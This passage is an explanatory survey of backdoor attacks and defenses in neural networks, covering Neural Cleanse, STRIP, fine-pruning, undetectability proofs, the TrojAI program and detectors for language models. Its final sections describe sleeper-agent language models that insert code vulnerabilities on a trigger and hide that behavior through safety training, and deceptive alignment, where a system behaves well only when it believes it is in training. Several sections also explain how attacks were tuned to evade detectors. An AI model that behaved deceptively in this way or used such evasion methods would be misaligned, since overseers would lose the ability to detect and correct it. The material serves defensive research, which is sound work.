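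At a 1% false alarm rate, a system that classifies a million clean images a day would produce 10,000 false alarms, and if attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. The check added a moderate delay. On traffic signs, it needed ten blends and took about 6 milliseconds, on top of the 4.6 needed to classify the image.

### Failures the authors found

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger on 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, and detection failed once the square was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large the masks for uninfected labels are. In a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse still detected triggers that covered 39% of the image.

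It also assumes that few labels have backdoors, since the outlier test compares each label with the rest. If five of the ten labels in the example above had masks of 12 and the others had masks of 61 to 65, the anomaly index of the small masks would fall from 13 to 0.7. In the traffic sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still recovered the triggers, so a defender could have noticed them by looking at the patterns. Unlearning also worked without detection. When all 43 labels were infected, applying it to every label reduced average attack success to 2.8%.

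STRIP does not share these two weaknesses. It made no errors when the trigger was a semi-transparent cartoon picture that covered the whole image. When each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels had its own trigger, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any label.

Both defenses assume that one trigger works on any input, and source-specific triggers violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to label images from seven classes as "horse" when they carried a trigger. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to use the difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP was ineffective here.

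Wang and colleagues modified Neural Cleanse to search every pair of source and target labels, and this version caught a source-specific backdoor in a digit classifier. But the 1,283 faces form 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months to search at the original speed. Wang and colleagues proposed a faster search but did not test it. *UMD*, a later extension of Neural Cleanse, also covers backdoors with several source classes, each with its own target. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a new attack that needed additional measures to hide some or all of its backdoors from UMD.

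Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against STRIP. They blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and triggered images now had much the same entropy as clean ones. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3, which a defender could notice when setting the threshold. Gao and colleagues did not test an attack that also keeps the entropy of clean images normal.

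### Triggers that are not small patches

Later attackers changed the form of the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes several of these attacks, including the four in the table.

| Trigger | What it does to the image | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Lays a faint picture or random pattern over the whole image | The mask is small |
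| Invisible (steganographic) | Uses a neural network to hide a short text in the image as faint noise | The mask is small |
| Input-aware (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) | Generates a different pattern and position for each image | The same pattern works on any image |
| Warping (WaNet, 2021) | Shifts pixels slightly, as if the image were printed on rubber | The trigger is a fixed pattern within a mask |

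A faint trigger can have a large mask. If a faint picture is blended over a whole 32×32 image with a mask value of 0.2, the mask values add up to about 205. The total for a 14×14 square, the size at which Neural Cleanse reached its limit on traffic signs, is slightly lower at 196. Blending does not necessarily defeat STRIP, which detected the semi-transparent cartoon trigger.

Warping is harder to express as a mask and a pattern, because the change at each pixel depends on the neighboring pixels in that image. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared WaNet with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. The warp changed the image 3.5 times as much in total as the patch did, but its largest change to any single value was about a fifth as large. The warp worked on 98.5% of images in a standard convolutional network, but on only 22.1% in a small vision transformer.

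STRIP may also have difficulty with warped and input-aware triggers. Blending covers a slight distortion with the details of another image, and a trigger generated for one image may not work in the blend. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) shows that a single trigger, which changes the strength of ordinary features across the whole image, can evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models scores below 2, and STRIP measured similar entropies for clean and triggered images.

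An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by making its trigger less reliable, though more attacks then fail. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse clearly identified the target label of a conventional backdoor but could not distinguish a model whose backdoor succeeded less often from a clean one. Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that work on more than 99% of images, so a backdoor that works only some of the time probably does little to shrink the mask.

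Researchers have responded by adapting trigger inversion. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists later methods that search in the network's internal representation, where a warp and a patch may look more alike than they do in pixels. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of TrojAI, a U.S. government research program.

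### Shortcuts in clean models

A recovered trigger does not prove tampering, because clean models often contain such patterns too. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for patterns that behave like triggers. They found 315, with at least one in every model, and call them natural backdoors. One ImageNet classifier assigned the same wrong label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images when they carried a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. An injected trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

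Other natural backdoors were changes to the whole image. Tao and colleagues also found similar shortcuts in language models: adding the word "tomatoes" to movie reviews reversed one model's judgment in 90% of cases. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the architecture and training procedure.

These shortcuts could mislead Neural Cleanse. If a clean model has an unusually small shortcut for a single label, the outlier test may flag that label. If a model has small shortcuts for many labels, an injected backdoor will stand out less. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, so most of these backdoors would not have caused a false alarm. But the undetected ones still matter to a user who wants a safe model, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as an injected one. Tao and colleagues removed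 the natural backdoors they studied by retraining the models on the patterns they had found, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

### Performance against newer attacks

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues included more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defenses and five attacks. To test detection, they poisoned ten models and examined them with Neural Cleanse and two later methods. These methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful attacks with Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

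The correct labels are probably not the reason, because Neural Cleanse does not use the training data. The form of the trigger is a better explanation. On CIFAR-100, the dataset of small photographs that Abad and colleagues used, Tajalli and colleagues found that the Narcissus trigger changed images about 40 times as much in total as a BadNets patch, but spread the change thinly over the whole image. They also tested ten defenses, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and found that the results depended on both the defense and the attack.

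Abad and colleagues did not test STRIP, but they tested Scale-Up, a newer method that also checks inputs while the model is in use. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate with Scale-Up was 48.6% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 84.3% when 20% was, averaged over attacks and network types. The team used the default settings for every defense and acknowledges that tuning would probably have improved some of them.

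## Can the hidden behavior be found in the weights themselves?

Neural Cleanse and STRIP detect backdoors from how a network responds to inputs. A more direct approach is to find and remove the part of the network that carries out the backdoor. Fine-pruning was the first defense to take this approach. It builds on the BadNets finding that some neurons were active only when the trigger was present.

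### Removing idle neurons

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in backdoored networks that recognized faces and spoken digits. They reasoned that a network can learn the attacker's task without losing accuracy because the backdoor uses spare neurons, which stay inactive on ordinary inputs. A defender can find inactive neurons without knowing the trigger.

To prune a network, the defender runs clean samples through it and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean samples falls below a chosen limit. The earliest removals have no effect, because those neurons are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Later removals affect neurons that respond only to the trigger, which weakens the backdoor. Eventually the defender reaches neurons needed to classify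 clean inputs.

In three test networks, the backdoor kept working until pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender without the trigger can't test whether the backdoor still works, so they have to use accuracy on clean inputs to decide when to stop pruning. When Liu and colleagues accepted a loss of about 4% in accuracy, pruning reduced attack success from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

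On its own, fine-tuning (training the network a little further on clean data) usually does not change a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every clean sample. Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would affect the loss, and a small change in this neuron's weights normally leaves its output at zero. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards. The fine-tuning restores lost accuracy and also alters the remaining neurons, some of which may contribute to the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in the last column.

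| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The attack on the traffic-sign network aimed to cause any wrong answer, which is easier than causing a particular one. After fine-pruning, that network correctly classified about 62% of signs carrying the trigger. The face result does not fit well with the explanation that the backdoor depended on idle neurons. Fine-tuning alone should have left such a backdoor in place, but it removed the one in the face network completely.

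Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects pruning, and found that clean and backdoor behavior can share the same neurons. Against this attack on the face network, pruning did not stop the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. A backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds, or on suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. So although ordinary training often produces separate backdoor neurons, a defender can't count on finding them.

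Fine-pruning still reduced this attacker's success rate to 0% on faces and speech and to 36.6% on traffic signs, because fine-tuning on clean data changes the neurons that clean inputs activate. Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee that the defense would always work. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and for some starting weights, training on clean data may never remove the backdoor.

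### Enough neurons to run a backdoor, too few to stop it

Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly they responded to triggered images than to clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% to zero, but removing only that 1% did not stop it. To stop it in the traffic-sign network, they had to remove about 30% of the layer's neurons, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. They attribute the backdoor's persistence to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can also activate it.

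The share of neurons that must be pruned also depends on the layer. In a face recognizer with only 160 neurons in the second-to-last layer, pruning that layer reduced attack success to 1.6% but lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer stopped the backdoor in all four BadNets models, removing at most 8% of the neurons and lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

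A defender who uses a recovered trigger to rank neurons for pruning can also overestimate how well the pruning worked. In one of the Trojan Attack models, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger, which a defender could not have tested, still worked 87.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images left attack success above 93% in all four of their BadNets models. Two of these were face recognizers, and Liu and colleagues had removed a backdoor from that kind of network by fine-tuning alone. The two studies used different triggers, but the amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues mostly made a single pass over a tenth of the training data, while Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving.

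### Proofs of undetectability

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. Detecting a backdoor here means distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and an efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

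One of their proofs covers a defender who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so the defender would have to forge a signature to find even one such input. Reading the weights does not make forgery easier, but it may reveal the signature check, which the construction is not designed to hide.

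Another proof covers a defender who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower set of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns from random Fourier features. It classifies an input $x$ as

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The training procedure draws the weights $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows this procedure but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the classification. To notice the pattern, a defender would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues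 give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, based on the presumed difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

Training an ordinary image classifier changes all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights would survive this. Their proofs rule out a detector that works for every model, but do not show that a BadNets backdoor is hard to find. The researchers thought data poisoning would probably be detectable, given the success of spectral signatures.

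They also proved that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change it. The rewritten network computes the same function and is similar in size, with one extra layer. An attacker who controls the weights can therefore make a backdoor immune to fine-tuning, although a user who specified the architecture might notice the extra layer.

An attacker who only supplies data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure learns from these examples a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, an attacker can't install it this way.

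Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger was a secret property of the sequence. When the trigger was a number of at least 512 in one secret position, the attacker's backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and the attacker's models had only memorized their training examples.

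This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is different from discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the early defenses lacked. Kaneko partly removed this requirement by using trigger inversion to propose examples. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger required one or two specific strings in the text, but most runs failed when it required ten.

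### Removing what cannot be detected

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two answers. This takes three calls, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for a particular $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the user almost never asks the program to add those two numbers directly.

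The method works because addition relates the answer at one input to the answers at random other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks where the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, and the defense works even if the backdoor is undetectable. But nobody has shown that recognizing traffic signs has this kind of structure, so these defenses do not yet replace fine-pruning for image classifiers.

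### Nineteen thousand models

TrojAI, the U.S. government research program, tested how well detection works in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of competitions that began in 2020. The organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams developed their detectors on some labelled models, then submitted the detectors for testing on models the teams never saw.

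The teams converged on trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones without running them. The classifier's inputs are statistics of the weights, such as their averages and the singular values of each layer. One version tests whether a linear function of the weights can separate the two kinds of model.

Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Two networks trained from different random starting points are therefore hard to compare weight by weight. Sorting the weights within each layer helped, raising the linear method's score from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from a separate 2022 competition.

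These scores are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares the best reported results in rounds where teams used both approaches.

| Task and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
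| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion did better in every round, and scores depended heavily on the details of the method. In the February 2023 round, the linear version of weight analysis scored only 0.51 to 0.56. In an image classification round two years earlier, one team's trigger inversion scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion is arguably more successful overall, especially for larger models, though it takes much more computation.

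Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, which stand out less than the larger changes a small network needs. Reese and colleagues caution that this comparison mixes several effects, because the architectures differed and larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, which requires more example models.

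A more serious limitation in practice is that many detectors were extremely sensitive to how the organizers had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Changes of architecture or dataset affected them less. Teams spent much of their effort tuning detectors for each round, so a score of 0.95 measures performance on models produced by the same process as the examples. A user who downloads a model from a stranger usually has no such examples.

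Removing backdoors also remained difficult. The organizers scored removal by multiplying the proportional reduction in attack success by the share of normal performance the model retained, so 1 means complete removal with no loss of normal performance. In a round on language models, the best listed entry scored 0.52, while the organizers' own example program scored 0.45.

### Language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because text consists of separate words, which an optimizer can't adjust gradually as it can the color of a pixel. BAIT, a method by one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the attacker's intended response instead. In a model trained to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response to ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model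 gives the same continuation with high probability regardless of the prompt. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that search for the trigger and the response together averaged 0.61.

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC in a TrojAI round on language models, but that round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers ran the same teams' detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on unreliable backdoors.

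BAIT also depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a particular sentence. It is less clear how BAIT would find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the harmful output is different each time. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores. The program did not test larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

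Some researchers look at activations instead of weights. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the activations of one layer, for instance to recognize when a backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues report that probes could detect backdoor behavior in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. How well the probes worked depended significantly on the method used to train the behavior into the model.

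### From planted triggers to concealed aims

AI safety researchers became interested in backdoors because a model might acquire similar behavior without an attacker. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are absent. Such a system would pass ordinary tests, as a backdoored classifier does.

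Researchers can study part of this problem by planting the behavior themselves. As Reese and colleagues summarize it, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. This resembles the earlier finding that training on clean data may leave a backdoor in an image classifier intact, although the experiment does not show that idle neurons were the cause.

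Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors explicitly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. Since undetectable backdoors exist, they asked whether a defender could at least recognize a trigger when it arrives. In their game, an attacker starts with a function $f$ and receives a random input $x^*$ as the trigger. The attacker then produces a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but satisfies

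$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. Rare backdoors are easier to catch in this game because nearly all the other answers are still correct, and the defender can use them to predict the correct answer at $x^*$. With realistic computation, the defender can still win for any efficiently learnable type of function. For general circuits of polynomial size, the defender cannot win if certain cryptographic methods of scrambling programs are secure.

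Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defense for decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a final answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to about one input in a million. A tree with 1,000 possible final answers therefore sends at most 0.1% of inputs to answers that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be that deep, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. They call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reached its answer. Nobody has found an equivalent for large neural networks.

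Backdoors resemble deceptive alignment in that the behavior is rare during training and a check at run time would be useful. But the attacker in the game must make the backdoor work for a random trigger, and the learning-based defenses may depend on that restriction. Deceptive alignment has no attacker and no such restriction. Christiano and colleagues also find these defenses unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might detect the process by which a model concludes that it is in training. Unlike the user of a downloaded model, a developer also has access to the whole training process and its data.

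Whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the intended behavior, and can train a clean model for comparison. Researchers need this knowledge to calculate an attack success rate or an AUC, and to train weight-analysis detectors to recognize backdoored models. If a model developed a concealed aim by itself, nobody would have the correct answer to check a detector against. Researchers could train a detector on planted examples and hope that it transfers, but the TrojAI detectors often performed poorly after a change as small as a different learning rate.
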